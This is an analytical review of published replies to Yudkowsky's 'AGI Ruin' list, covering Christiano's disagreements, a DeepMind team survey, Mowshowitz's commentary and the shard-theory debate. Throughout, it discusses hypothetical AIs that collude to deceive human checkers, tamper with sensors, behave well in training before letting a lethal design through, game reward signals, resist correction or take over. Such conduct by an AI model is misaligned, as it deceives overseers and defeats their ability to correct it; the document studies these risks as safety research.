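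Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that tries to fool people, which Kempe wasn't doing, and most of the experience Christiano appeals to comes from people checking the work of honest colleagues. Christiano's own list of difficulties from the ELK report includes an AI that tampers with sensors in ways people couldn't recognise even if they examined its proposed actions for a very long time. He could reply that alignment research is easier to judge than an action in the world. Still, "virtually every domain" is too strong if an AI is trying to deceive the person checking.

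People may be able to use one AI to check another AI's nanotechnology design. In item 35, Yudkowsky expects the two AIs to make a deal and deceive the humans. In disagreement 24, Christiano responds that realistic proposals mostly don't rely on the checker's goals. Developers would use gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network towards better scores, to train an AI to raise compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. A checker that let bad designs through would score badly, and training would change it.

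He also argues that Yudkowsky's position depends on two claims both being true. The first is that AIs will cooperate with each other against people. The second is that nothing people can verify and train for would make AIs work as checks on one another. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky jumps between the two, which hides that he has to defend both.

Yudkowsky defends the first part in item 35 by imagining AIs that can verify each other's promises. Christiano thinks early AIs will be too messy for this (disagreement 23). They couldn't verify a promise by reading each other's code, and would have to judge each other by behaviour, much as people do. That makes a secret deal riskier for both.

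His answer to the second part is less convincing, because it conflicts with agreement 15. If AIs with a very wide range of goals would all score well in training, one of them could raise excellent objections throughout training and then let a lethal design through. Christiano needs another reason to expect the good behaviour to continue. He also admits he may have misunderstood item 35, which could be a reply to "random things people say on the internet" rather than to serious proposals.

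Yudkowsky also distrusts such schemes because he expects any AI capable of a pivotal act to be so good at manipulating people that debates between AIs would be pointless. Christiano replies in disagreement 25 that superhuman research could easily come before superhuman persuasion. He argues that developers will train AIs primarily for research, give them tools designed for it and have many of them work on it together, whereas an AI trying to win a debate often has to manipulate people on its own.

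### Doing without a pivotal act

In disagreement 5, Christiano rejects the pivotal act, the middle step in the argument from item 4 to item 9. He thinks aligned AIs could greatly reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

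One commenter doubted that people would let aligned AIs use up enough of the "free energy" a dangerous AI could exploit. An out-of-control AI would be willing to hack into nuclear weapons systems or break national laws, but few people would trust even a supposedly aligned AI to do those things first. Another commenter asked whether a convincing demonstration of what AI can do would encourage everyone else to build it. These are good reasons to think that aligned AIs would leave some openings for a dangerous one. But Christiano claims only that their smaller contributions would greatly reduce the risk.

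In disagreement 6, Christiano argues that an AI company strong enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over covertly, how effectively governments would respond and "how toxic this kind of plan is". He admits that persuading governments to restrict computing power by ordinary means would be an unusual success historically, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is by any route. MIRI's later campaign for a worldwide halt also relies on persuading governments by ordinary means.

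In disagreement 21, Christiano says that most of the hopes he mentions, including checking AI research and imitating human thought, are not part of his central plans. He argues that only one of the hopes has to work. Three independent hopes with a 20% chance each would give a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. He also thinks a good deal of the probability of survival comes from worlds where alignment turns out fairly easy, although his own research is about cases where almost everything goes wrong.

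The arithmetic assumes that the three hopes are independent. If all three would fail for the same reason, having three is hardly better than having one. Yudkowsky gives such a reason in item 15, where he argues that a rapid gain in capability would break many safeguards at about the same time. How reassuring disagreement 21 is therefore depends on takeoff, the subject of disagreements 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy identified takeoff as one of the main sources of the whole dispute.

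### Predictions and the ideological Turing test

Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations, backed by pretty clear arguments, but asserts far more than they support. He attributes the rest of Yudkowsky's confidence to intuitions that Yudkowsky believes the last 20 years have confirmed.

If they have, Christiano argued, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who don't share those intuitions. He offered to make predictions on any questions Yudkowsky thought would test this, or to pick the questions himself, and guessed that Yudkowsky would do slightly worse than he would. He already counted two of Yudkowsky's predictions about how science works against him: that physicists were wrong about the existence of the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group and not a large industry.

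Yudkowsky could reply that his theory is about very powerful AI and predicts little about what happens before then. That might be true, and he could be right about the danger without ever winning a bet. But then the last 20 years can't have done much to confirm his intuitions either. Christiano compares this to two mathematicians whose intuitions about a theorem differ. If each formed those intuitions by proving similar theorems, they should settle the matter with a proof. Likewise, if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from reasoning, he should lay out that reasoning for others to examine.

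One commenter thought this asked too much, because experts can have correct intuitions that they can't yet put into words. On this view, an expert's confidence should depend on being right, however hard it is to convince others. Another commenter, who had debated Yudkowsky, agreed that this was possible but said such intuitions still usually have to show up in some kind of prediction. Four years later, commenters under *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* still complained that they couldn't access Yudkowsky's detailed intuitions. They thought this hurt MIRI's campaign for a treaty, which is more likely to succeed if technical experts believe that an indefinite stop is better than trying hard to solve alignment.

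Christiano also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, in which a person has to state an opponent's view so well that people who hold it can't tell he doesn't. The standard is reasonable, but Christiano has some trouble meeting it himself. Of the four items he cites by number, he missed a qualification in item 13 and admits he may have misunderstood item 35. He may also have misread item 11. He took Yudkowsky to be dismissing the idea that an AI could learn from millions of small, safe tasks and apply what it learned to a large project. A commenter, who wasn't sure either, thought Yudkowsky meant that such training either leaves the AI too weak for the large project or produces general intelligence that kills everyone when put to work on it.

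### What the comments added

The same commenter got Christiano to retract part of disagreement 22. Christiano had argued that AIs don't need a superhuman understanding of the world to transform it, because they are so fast and cheap to run, and that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete before they reached that understanding. The commenter thought "obsolete" was a high bar if taken literally. Christiano agreed that the second claim was incorrect, and *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* now marks it "retracted". He still expected AIs to contribute a lot to alignment research, possibly more than people do, but he thought people would still have significant room to contribute.

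The correction matters because Christiano's hopes rely partly on AIs helping with alignment before they become too dangerous. If they still need human researchers at that stage, the slower human work could delay them. The numbered list also made the correction easy. The commenter named the point, and Christiano conceded it and left the rest of the post unchanged.

When LessWrong users reviewed the best posts of 2022, one praised Christiano's for helping to show that most people working on the problem were closer to him than to Yudkowsky. The reviewer was still sending it to newcomers who saw the debate as a single "safety" camp against a camp of optimists. The reviewer also thought it showed that stating one's beliefs could be useful, even without much justification. That seems right, since readers learn exactly where an informed colleague disagrees with Yudkowsky, but they often have to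 look elsewhere for a reason to side with either of them.

The post contains no overall probability of doom, but Christiano gave one in the comments after someone remarked that Yudkowsky's tone conveyed an urgency that more measured writing lacked. He put his risk of "losing control of the universe" through AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%", and thought extinction a bit less likely. One reader was relieved, having expected a figure between 30% and 90%.

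Christiano also guessed a 15% chance of a singularity (roughly, a runaway transformation of the world by AI) by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He asked a commenter who expected it sooner whether a shorter timeline should change any of his disagreements. The commenter thought most would stay the same, but that Christiano's estimate of the chance of doom should be significantly higher if he came to see a 50% chance of a singularity by 2030.

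## The DeepMind alignment team's survey of the 43 items

Christiano wrote as an individual and mostly chose his own points. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published almost two months later, eight members of the team took Yudkowsky's list more or less as he wrote it and gave verdicts on its items one at a time.

The results are a poor guide to what other machine learning researchers believed. Only eight people responded, when the company's two alignment teams had roughly 20 to 25 full-time members, and all of them had already chosen to work on alignment. One respondent strongly agreed with item 1, that AI can exceed human ability, and thought it might be a major source of disagreement with machine learning researchers in general.

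### How the team collected its verdicts

The team gave each item a label of a few words and a summary of one or two sentences, usually copied from the bold type in Yudkowsky's list. The eight respondents graded each item, with "unclear" as the middle verdict, and could add a comment. Some looked at the original items while answering and others only at the summaries, but all had read the full list at some point.

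The summaries sometimes left out the reasoning. Item 5 became "We can't just build a very weak system", without Yudkowsky's point that someone else would then build a stronger one. Two people disagreed with it "on principle", because they thought researchers should work on ways to reduce the danger with fairly narrow systems. They added that this was a problem to solve, not something people could "just do", and Yudkowsky could accept most of this argument.

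Before publishing the results, the team sorted the answers in each row from agree to disagree, so no column represents a single person. Readers can count how many of the eight respondents agreed with an item, but they can't trace one person's answers across items.

Sorting the answers in each row hides who gave them, which is a serious loss when the items form a chain. Suppose that four of the eight respondents accept item 4 (the world can't just decide not to build AGI) and four accept item 5. The rows would look the same whether half the respondents accepted both steps or nobody did. The survey also gives no doom estimates for the eight, so readers can't check which verdicts tend to go with a high estimate.

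*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an earlier survey that also went to DeepMind, avoided this problem by plotting each person's answers to two questions as a single point. Readers could see whether people who gave a high answer to one question also gave a high answer to the other. Two questions are much easier to plot than 43, but the DeepMind team could have labelled its respondents A to H and kept each person's answers in one column, as in the blank template that Krakovna later shared. In such a small team, though, colleagues might have recognised one another from their answers.

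A few of the free comments show links between items that the ratings leave out. One person agreed with item 5 "assuming #4", and someone agreed with item 9, on running a system that could kill everyone, only if item 5 was true. Read on their own, however, the comments make the team seem more hostile to the list than it was. Items 18, 28 and 36 were among the most widely accepted, but nobody commented on them. Item 16, on whether training gives an AI the goal it rewards, was also widely accepted, but its only comment came from someone who found the claim "more false than not".

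### Where the eight agreed and where they split

The team's summary singles out 29 of the 43 items, in three groups. The other 14 fell somewhere in between.

| Part of the list | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Split the team | Not singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9: a dangerous AI and a single attempt | 1, 2, 8 | 6 | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 3 |
| 10–15: from safe conditions to dangerous ones | 14 | none | 13, 15 | 10, 11, 12 |
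| 16–24: what training puts into an AI | 16, 18, 23 | 24 | 17, 21, 22 | 19, 20 |
| 25–33: watching the AI | 28 | none | 30, 32, 33 | 25, 26, 27, 29, 31 |
| 34–36: other schemes | 36 | none | 35 | 34 |
| 37–43: the state of the field | none | 39, 42 | 38, 41, 43 | 37, 40 |

Most of the widely accepted items are about what a powerful AI could do and why it would be hard to align. The team largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2), that the abilities people want from an AI will also work for things they don't want (8), and that developers have no reliable way to measure whether an output is aligned (18). They also agreed that a powerful AI would consider options nobody had foreseen (28), and that the people guarding it would be a weak point (36).

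The team agreed much less with Yudkowsky's chain of argument from item 4 to item 9. It split on four of the five steps and mostly rejected the other, item 6 on the pivotal act. So these researchers largely shared Yudkowsky's fear of a misaligned superintelligence, but disagreed about whether anyone would be forced to build something that dangerous to stop everyone else.

On item 6, the team accepted that something has to end the period in which anyone might build an unaligned AGI, but objected to the assumption that a few people would end it with one sudden, unilateral action. One respondent thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment research, and expected most of the world to oppose building anything so ambitious and dangerous. Another mostly agreed with the item and disliked only the word "act", since a strategy that people could understand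 and carry out at a human pace would probably be enough. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require a sudden action, but his usual example is burning all the GPUs, so the team's reading was reasonable.

In the comments, one reader argued that explaining the risks helps only if it eventually stops everyone who owns a computer from destroying the world. Another asked whether the team thought a pivotal act was unlikely to be needed or thought it was harmful to talk about. Krakovna answered that it was mainly the former, and that most of the team would give a low probability to needing one. A colleague added that they didn't expect to reduce the risk to zero without a pivotal act, but thought other strategies would reduce it more.

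The remaining rejections are less important to the case for doom. In item 24, Yudkowsky says people confuse two approaches to alignment, building an AI that accepts correction and building one that can safely act on its own, and so overlook that each is unworkable. The team didn't think many researchers were confused about this, and hoped that the difficulties of the first approach could be overcome. Most also rejected the claim in item 39 that a researcher has to come up with all the arguments unaided to make progress. One called it "obviously contradicted by any existing research field". Like Christiano, the team doubted that a world needs Yudkowsky's kind of plan to survive (item 42).

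Some of the splits come from the items' wording. On item 15, one respondent doubted that fast capability gains are likely, accepted that such gains would break safeguards, and chose "unclear". On item 38, about whether the safety field works on the right problems, two people chose "unclear" because they couldn't evaluate the claim without knowing who counts as part of the field. These answers all count as "unclear" in a tally, though the item 15 respondent had definite opinions on both halves of the item.

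Item 33, the claim that an AI's thinking is utterly alien, divided people more deeply. One respondent disagreed because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds studying the same world tend to form the same concepts. Another agreed, but only for highly intelligent AI. A team member commented that the question matters because if an AI has a recognisable concept such as "am I deceiving the humans", researchers might be able to find it with interpretability tools, even if many of its other concepts are strange. The same person had forgotten their original verdict and now leaned towards "unclear".

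### When "agree" comes with a reservation

Everyone who commented on item 3, the first critical try, mostly agreed with it. Two of them also called it misleading and referred readers to Christiano's first disagreement, that researchers can learn a lot beforehand. A third wasn't sure that a failed attempt at alignment would be as irrecoverable as making no attempt. This person also pointed out that if "dangerous" just means that failure leads to extinction, the item is true by definition and gives no information about how capable a dangerous AI would have to be or how likely people are to fail.

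The fourth suggested that getting alignment right on the first critical try might largely mean "throttle capability until we get alignment right". On this view, developers could keep their systems below the dangerous level until they were ready for the try. Yudkowsky's reply, in item 4, is that rivals won't wait. These respondents accepted that there will be a first critical try, but questioned whether it has to come early, whether people will be unprepared and whether failure has to be fatal. Item 3 is as frightening as Yudkowsky intends only if all three are true.

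Item 14 was one of the most widely accepted. The team summarized it as the claim that some problems may not appear naturally until an AI is already in a position to do fatal harm. Both commenters mostly agreed but added that researchers could still study such problems in advance, and one suggested creating similar examples on purpose. Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from staged examples will hold when the opportunity is real. The verdicts on item 14 don't resolve this disagreement, because the item only covers when the problems would appear if nobody went looking for them.

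Item 13 makes a similar claim, that many of the problems of superintelligence won't naturally appear in weaker systems. The team split on it, although the comments are much the same as those on item 14. One respondent chose "mostly disagree" for item 13 and wrote that researchers would get demonstrations of the problems. Under item 14, someone chose "mostly agree" and wrote that researchers could create examples. The wording explains part of the difference, since item 13 uses "many" where item 14 uses "some". But some people also seem to have graded the literal claim, while others graded the pessimistic conclusion they thought Yudkowsky wanted to draw from it.

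The four comments on item 26 show this most clearly. In that item, Yudkowsky says that discovering that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill everyone doesn't by itself enable anyone to build a stronger AI that isn't. All four commenters mostly agreed, but they explained why they still wanted to be able to detect such a plan. One hoped that developers would use interpretability during training, so that such an AI never came into existence. Another thought conclusive proof that a prototype was trying to kill people would "massively" change the position of companies and governments.

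If that second respondent is right, the discovery could make it possible to stop AI development, and item 4 would then be false. So the real dispute is about item 4, on which the team was split. Someone who saw only the favourable verdicts on item 26 would miss it.

Respondents called the item misleading, or "misleadingly true", in comments on eight items (3, 14, 20, 23, 25, 26, 27 and 32). The verdict on all eight was "mostly agree". Readers can't tell whether this reaction was common or came from one or two people repeatedly, because the team removed the link between respondents and their answers.

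Some disagreements were just as qualified. One person mostly disagreed with item 4 but accepted that "just" deciding not to build AGI doesn't work, and admitted to having no stable solution in mind. Another disagreed with item 43, that too few people have understood the risks, because they thought anyone with a lower doom estimate basically has to disagree with it. Since that verdict followed from the doom estimate, it can't count as separate evidence for optimism.

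### The missing second score

The team wished it had collected a separate score for each item's severity. This would have helped most with items like 26. A respondent could have scored it high for truth and low for severity, and readers would not have mistaken the "mostly agree" for pessimism. It would also have helped with item 23, that corrigibility is unnatural for an AI that chooses its actions by their consequences. Two respondents agreed with this, but one thought developers could avoid building an AI that reasons purely in that way, and the other rejected what seemed to be Yudkowsky's view that everything tends towards such reasoning. They would presumably have scored the item high for truth and lower for severity.

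A second score for severity would not fix everything. Item 15 would still need to be split in two for respondents who accept only one of its claims. An item's severity also depends on other items. For example, item 9 is more alarming if rivals leave a cautious developer no choice, so a respondent who rejected item 4 might call item 9 true but harmless. A useful severity score would have to specify which other items respondents should assume, and readers would still need to see each person's answers together.

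*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* had a related problem in June 2026. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum rated their agreement with its statements about alignment, one of which was that robust alignment requires some relevant intervention during pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. One respondent, Michael Dickens, thought this was the wrong question because he didn't expect any current approach to work. Jasmine Brazilek replied that the wording was meant to put people who want a new paradigm on the "disagree" side too. Dickens would then have given the same answer as someone who thinks the later stages of training are enough, even though he is very pessimistic about current methods and that person is fairly hopeful.

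### What the team has said since

Krakovna returned to the survey in a review, probably written around the end of 2023 for LessWrong's annual vote on the best posts of the previous year. She hadn't run the survey again, but she expected that the overall distribution of verdicts still held for the current team or had moved somewhat towards disagreement. She also commented on some of the team's seven cruxes, mostly hopefully. For example, she had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, and she found the best language models "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability".

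She had hoped that other groups would run the survey too. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she knew nobody used it, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts why they disagree, but did not ask them about Yudkowsky's 43 items. The eight sets of verdicts from 2022 therefore seem to be the only ones experts have given on the 43 items in a survey, and they predate ChatGPT.

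AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), an interview with a DeepMind research scientist, describes the company's safety approach. The approach assumes that human ability is not a ceiling for AI, which matches the team's agreement with item 1, and that progress will be approximately continuous, though it could accelerate. Similarly, in 2022 one respondent agreed with item 1 but not with the implication that progress would be discontinuous, and another pointed out under item 15 that fast gains need not be discontinuous.

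In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance that AI causes human extinction over the next 15 years at around 10%. She thought there was strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the goals people specify, with more than 70 recorded examples. She found the evidence that they seek power quite uncertain, and thought language models might not naturally pursue goals. If they don't, item 23 could be true without applying to them.

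Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is more openly sceptical. He was already writing with the team in 2022, according to Krakovna's collection of its posts (under her username, Vika), but outsiders can't tell whether he was one of the eight. On 4 December 2025, Wiblin interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Speaking for himself, not the company, Shah said he knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he found it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' 2023 interview, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, had already described him as unconvinced that there were very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome.

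One of Shah's arguments concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts tasks and developers reward it for good results. He accepts that developers could easily train an AI to deceive them without meaning to, and that this may even be likely. But he expects them to train it on tasks lasting a month at most, so he thinks the natural prediction is an AI that cheats to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world would make sense only for an AI with a far more ambitious, longer-term goal. He admits that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and that he has no argument to rule this out.

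Shah can accept item 16, that training may produce an unintended goal, without finding it very severe, because many such goals would give an AI no reason to take over. This is less reassuring if training tasks get longer, and a company that wants an AI to manage year-long projects has an obvious reason to lengthen them.

Shah was originally worried about the difficulty of overseeing an AI whose reasoning people can't follow. He said that current systems aren't capable enough to pose that problem, so he doesn't rely on their good behaviour. Like several respondents in 2022, he expects people to see many of the problems early and make progress on them. He also grants that the methods will have to keep working once an AI is powerful enough to take over, and that an AI might behave well until then.

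When Wiblin brought up Yudkowsky, Shah mostly declined to argue. He described Yudkowsky's case as a very deep worldview, and said that whenever he disputes one part of it, another part seems to supply a different meaning. He accepted the case as a reason to think misaligned goals are plausible, but didn't see how Yudkowsky gets from there to "extremely likely".

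## Other replies: sympathetic commentary, rejected premises and private lists

Unlike Christiano and the DeepMind respondents, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) didn't work on alignment. He warned readers at the start of *On AGI Ruin* that he lacked technical knowledge and would be wrong in many ways. He hadn't planned to write it, but many people wanted his opinion and anonymous sponsors paid for his time. He shares most of Yudkowsky's worry and comments on all 43 items.

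Before he gets to the items, he condenses the list into ten claims and says how far he accepts each one.

| Mowshowitz's verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Fully agrees | A powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone. Safety methods for weak AGIs fail on powerful ones. Most safety work is useless for making a powerful AGI safe. Most attempts at safety end up advancing AI capabilities instead. People could solve the problem if they had time and could survive failures. |
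| Mostly agrees | The only known pivotal acts need a powerful AGI. Nobody has a useful plan, and hardly anyone but Yudkowsky understands the problem. Nobody knows what is going on inside these systems. |
| Least convinced | AGI arrives roughly on schedule, and within two years of the first group five more can build one. |
| Agrees that it follows from the rest | Doom. |

Yudkowsky doesn't explicitly say in his list that safety work mostly advances capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks this claim follows from the list and is centrally important, because it would mean that recruiting more people into AI safety could do harm. Someone trying to refute Yudkowsky would have little reason to look for a missing claim that makes his position bleaker.

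### Where a sympathetic reader hesitates

Mowshowitz answers many items with "Yes, obviously". His largest doubt is about the two-year deadline in item 4, which he thinks assumes either that AGI needs no more deep insights or that any such insight will quickly leak or occur to several groups. He points out that people have sometimes tried to tell everyone about an innovation and been ignored, and that the leading group might be far more competent than the sixth. He suspects Yudkowsky is counting on thieves to steal the code, and he doubts they would know what to take or how to use it.

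He still expects a deadline of some kind, and he thinks the probability of doom is unacceptable even if all his optimistic doubts are right. A critic who wanted to reject the whole argument might have stopped at item 4, since the chain leading to the pivotal act depends on it.

In item 20, Yudkowsky says that an AI which perfectly learned to maximise human ratings would kill the people giving them. Mowshowitz thinks this would be true of an AI that took control of its raters, but that one that merely told them what they liked to hear would be making an error that politicians also make and that people often survive. He imagines an AI that exactly matches the ratings of a realistic team, one answer at a time. He thinks that he or Yudkowsky could probably use it to carry out a pivotal act without killing a billion people, which is Yudkowsky's standard for success.

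This is a good objection because it accepts Yudkowsky's definition and shows that one of his difficulties may not be fatal on its own. As Mowshowitz says, it depends on nobody having trained the AI to plan far ahead for better ratings.

Mowshowitz answers item 23, about corrigibility, with "Yes". He then describes something that looks like corrigibility in people, some of whom care more about preserving the procedure that decides whether to remove them than about winning under it. They argue their case within the rules, much as an official campaigns to stay in office, but accept the decision if they lose. Mowshowitz admits that this tends to fail when the person expects to die or a disaster to follow, and he has no doubt that current methods would fail in an AGI. He still calls himself a mild optimist about corrigibility.

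A tally would include only Mowshowitz's "Yes". He says he leads with it because more than 99% of people need to hear that corrigibility is extremely hard, but the few who might work on it need to hear the rest. His verdict is partly advice to a particular audience.

Mowshowitz also agrees with some conclusions without being persuaded by the arguments for them. He accepts item 21, that capabilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does, but isn't convinced that Yudkowsky's reasoning is right. He accepts item 34, on the hope of keeping a balance among many superintelligences, because he already believed it, and says the text won't convince anyone who didn't. These comments could be more useful to Yudkowsky than a hostile "disagree", because they show which arguments fail to persuade even a friendly reader.

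His agreement is weaker evidence that the items are true. He credits Yudkowsky with training him over the years to notice lethal problems that other people miss, so their judgments are far from independent.

### Human beings as evidence against item 19

Mowshowitz had a vaguer doubt about item 19, which seemed to him "like something you can overcome". Yudkowsky says there that no known way exists to use rewards and sensory inputs to give an AI goals about particular things in the world, rather than about fairly shallow features of its inputs. For example, developers who reward an AI whenever its camera shows a diamond might get an AI whose goal is to obtain diamonds, or one whose goal is for the camera to show them. Taping a photograph of a diamond over the lens would achieve the second goal.

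Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued for that doubt in the comments under Christiano's post. People reliably come to care about real things, such as dogs and other people, and not only about their own sensations. They also keep caring when their picture of the world changes. Children are still excited about animals after learning that animals are made of cells, and physicists still love their families after learning to describe them in terms of quantum mechanics. Turner concluded that the human genome must have some mechanism for overcoming the problem in item 19, and he thought it probably used fairly crude reward signals.

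His proposed mechanism is called shard theory. When a child tries juice and likes it, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to drinking it. Those thoughts include the child's concept of juice, so the child comes to value juice itself. Turner calls the result a "shard" of value, which makes the child more likely to choose plans that lead to more juice. A mind gradually builds many shards, mostly around concepts it learns early and uses often.

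The theory also gives a different reading of the evolution analogy in Yudkowsky's item 16. On Turner's account, reward can only make people value something they are already thinking about. Our ancestors never thought about genetic fitness while being rewarded, so they couldn't come to value it. AI developers might do better if they rewarded an AI for thoughts about something it already understood. Yudkowsky and Turner both use humans as their example, but Turner looks at what the brain's own learning achieves rather than at what natural selection failed to instil.

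Another commenter accepted much of this but denied that it solved item 19. In the commenter's view, people show that a mind can care about external things, and that the process which produces a mind can lead predictably to certain values. Parents, for example, don't wonder whether their children will grow up to care about door hinges. But AI developers have to choose values in advance and then successfully instill them, which nobody did with humans, and which natural selection failed to do if it counts as the designer.

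Turner at first wasn't sure why the choice mattered so much. He then suggested that developers need a process they can steer to aim an AI at dogs, rocks, cheese wheels or "cooperating with humans". The commenter agreed that this was the missing piece. Turner also granted that, strictly speaking, evolution had failed at alignment.

So human beings are good evidence against a strong version of item 19, which says that training by reward can produce only a concern for sensations and reward. They are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's actual claim that nobody knows how to aim an AI at a particular thing. Still, Turner's argument makes the problem look more tractable, because researchers who understood how rewards produce human values might learn to control which values training produces.

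As a test case for that kind of control, MIRI researchers had already asked how to build an AI that definitely maximises the amount of diamond in the world. One critic summarised Turner's proposal as training an AI around diamonds, adjusting its rewards and hoping that some concern for diamonds survived. The critic expected the AI to end up valuing rough correlates of what its training had rewarded, and then to fill the universe with something that wasn't really diamond. Another objection was that the theory didn't explain how a collection of shards turns into a rational agent. One of its defenders conceded a substantial gap there. By 2023 neither side had an AI that could settle the matter, and people were arguing about item 19 again in 2026.

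### When the disagreement is about the framework

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, wrote in the same thread that he disagreed with the list in multiple places but hadn't written the disagreements up. He thought Yudkowsky was using "a deeply mistaken framing" of values and of how learning produces them. From his own framing he drew several hopeful conclusions:

- Human values are less fragile than they seem to people who examine their own.
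- The way people form values isn't especially strange compared with other ways a mind could do it.
- There is a fairly simple and common core to reflecting on values correctly, much as there is to scientific inference.
- An AI could share some human values and keep sharing them however capable it became, so even a partly misaligned AI might leave humanity in a tolerable state.

The third conclusion contradicts item 22, where Yudkowsky says that intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't. The fourth removes much of the threat in item 21. Pope could have marked both items, and probably several others, "disagree", but a reader counting his verdicts would have mistaken one objection for many, because most of those disagreements depend on his theory of learning being right.

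Agreement can mislead in the same way. In LessWrong's later review of 2022 posts, Turner wrote that Yudkowsky's reasoning steps were probably valid given his background assumptions, but Turner rejected those assumptions and thought most of the resulting worldview was irrelevant to real AI. Someone with that view could honestly mark "agree" on a conditional item while expecting its condition never to be met. The DeepMind survey, for instance, had no row for the list's assumptions about how learning works.

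Turner also complained that people who hold this worldview protect it from refutation by saying that modern AI systems "don't count". He believed that experiments on current systems provided plenty of evidence about alignment. Items 10 to 15 partly address this complaint, but it has some merit against anyone who cites a weak system's bad behaviour as a warning but dismisses good behaviour as uninformative.

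Critics of this sort have a harder job than Christiano had. Pope said that readers would need to understand his framework before they could tell whether to change their minds, and that it was very difficult to explain. Turner was holding back a document on shard theory because he feared that a bad explanation would put people off a good idea. He guessed that the theory had "clicked" for maybe ten readers.

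### "Why privately?!"

Turner and Pope were answering a question from Yudkowsky. A mathematics graduate student had mentioned under Christiano's post that they wrote a private list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people had feared others' reactions until Christiano spoke first, and said that anyone who thought they had a solution should talk.

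The student gave six reasons, in order of importance:

1. Turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work.
2. The student had no reputation in alignment, was trying to start a career in it, and feared looking like a "self-impressed newcomer".
3. Someone better established would probably write a better reply.
4. The ideas might be bad, or nobody might take them seriously.
5. The list had made the student angry, and a reply might have sounded angrier than intended.
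6. The student hoped to invite Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture at Harvard, though this was only about 1% of the hesitation.

Other commenters put more of the blame on Yudkowsky's tone. One told him that when a respected figure writes a long, angry post calling other people's efforts useless, many readers conclude that they should keep quiet even if they think they have a solution. Another, whose mental health had suffered from worrying about Yudkowsky's arguments, said they would never post their criticisms on LessWrong. A third thought the site demanded much better arguments from people who disagreed with Yudkowsky than from people who agreed with him.

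Yudkowsky suspected that people were anticipating hostility from others besides him. A commenter accepted this but said he could still reduce the fear a lot by behaving differently. Not everyone wanted him to change; one person trusted his feedback more because he was so blunt and obviously wasn't trying to impress anybody. Turner agreed that the social incentives around disagreeing with Yudkowsky were bad, but said he tried to ignore what Yudkowsky might think of him and ask only whether the claims were true.

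One commenter thought ordinary reluctance explained more than fear of contradicting a prominent person, because people often write notes to help themselves learn and don't publish them, doubting they would add anything. The commenter also thought LessWrong was pretty good at showing that it valued criticism. The student's answer partly supports the reluctance explanation, since the first reason was effort and the third would apply in any field. But the second and fifth are about reputation and Yudkowsky's tone, so both explanations seem partly right. The thread can't show which mattered more overall, because the people most afraid to comment were the least likely to explain themselves there.

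### What the published replies leave out

The student's private list shared eleven points with Christiano's, including the objections to the first critical try and the pivotal act. If most unpublished lists were like that, the public replies would give a fair idea of the objections but understate how many people held them.

The student also made points that Christiano hadn't. One, which contradicted both him and Yudkowsky, was that many commercial uses of AI might depend on solving alignment problems, because nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. If so, companies would have a reason to work on some of these problems early. Readers saw this argument only because the student mentioned the private list in a comment.

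Supporters of Yudkowsky hesitate too. Mowshowitz was afraid of making stupid errors, and needed encouragement and money. Commenting on items 7 and 11, he also said that if he found a weak pivotal act, he wouldn't write about it. The lack of published examples is therefore poor evidence that none exist. He also doubted Yudkowsky's inference in item 41 from the lack of other such lists. He argued that few people in AI safety have had enough practice as writers, and that readers would not have accepted so much ranting and contempt from anyone else.

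A few people did publish their responses. Lawsen (2022), in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, posted quick reactions two months after the list came out. He isn't an alignment researcher, and he recorded his own views before adjusting for those of the field, mainly to encourage others to do the same. Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, expanded a comment into a full-length reply more than two years after the list. These replies widen the range of authors, but both come from people who were willing to spend hours on Yudkowsky's argument.

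People willing to reply point by point are more likely to share some of Yudkowsky's worries. Ladish's *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's AGI Ruin* opens by saying that humanity is on an extremely dangerous path, and Christiano and Mowshowitz say much the same. One reader of Mowshowitz's commentary described many AI researchers outside alignment who were sincerely worried about social upheaval from their work but not much interested in Yudkowsky's "particular obsessions". Such researchers have little reason to judge 43 points one by one, so counting the published replies would overstate how many AI researchers accept Yudkowsky's basic concerns.

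## The few questions behind many disagreements

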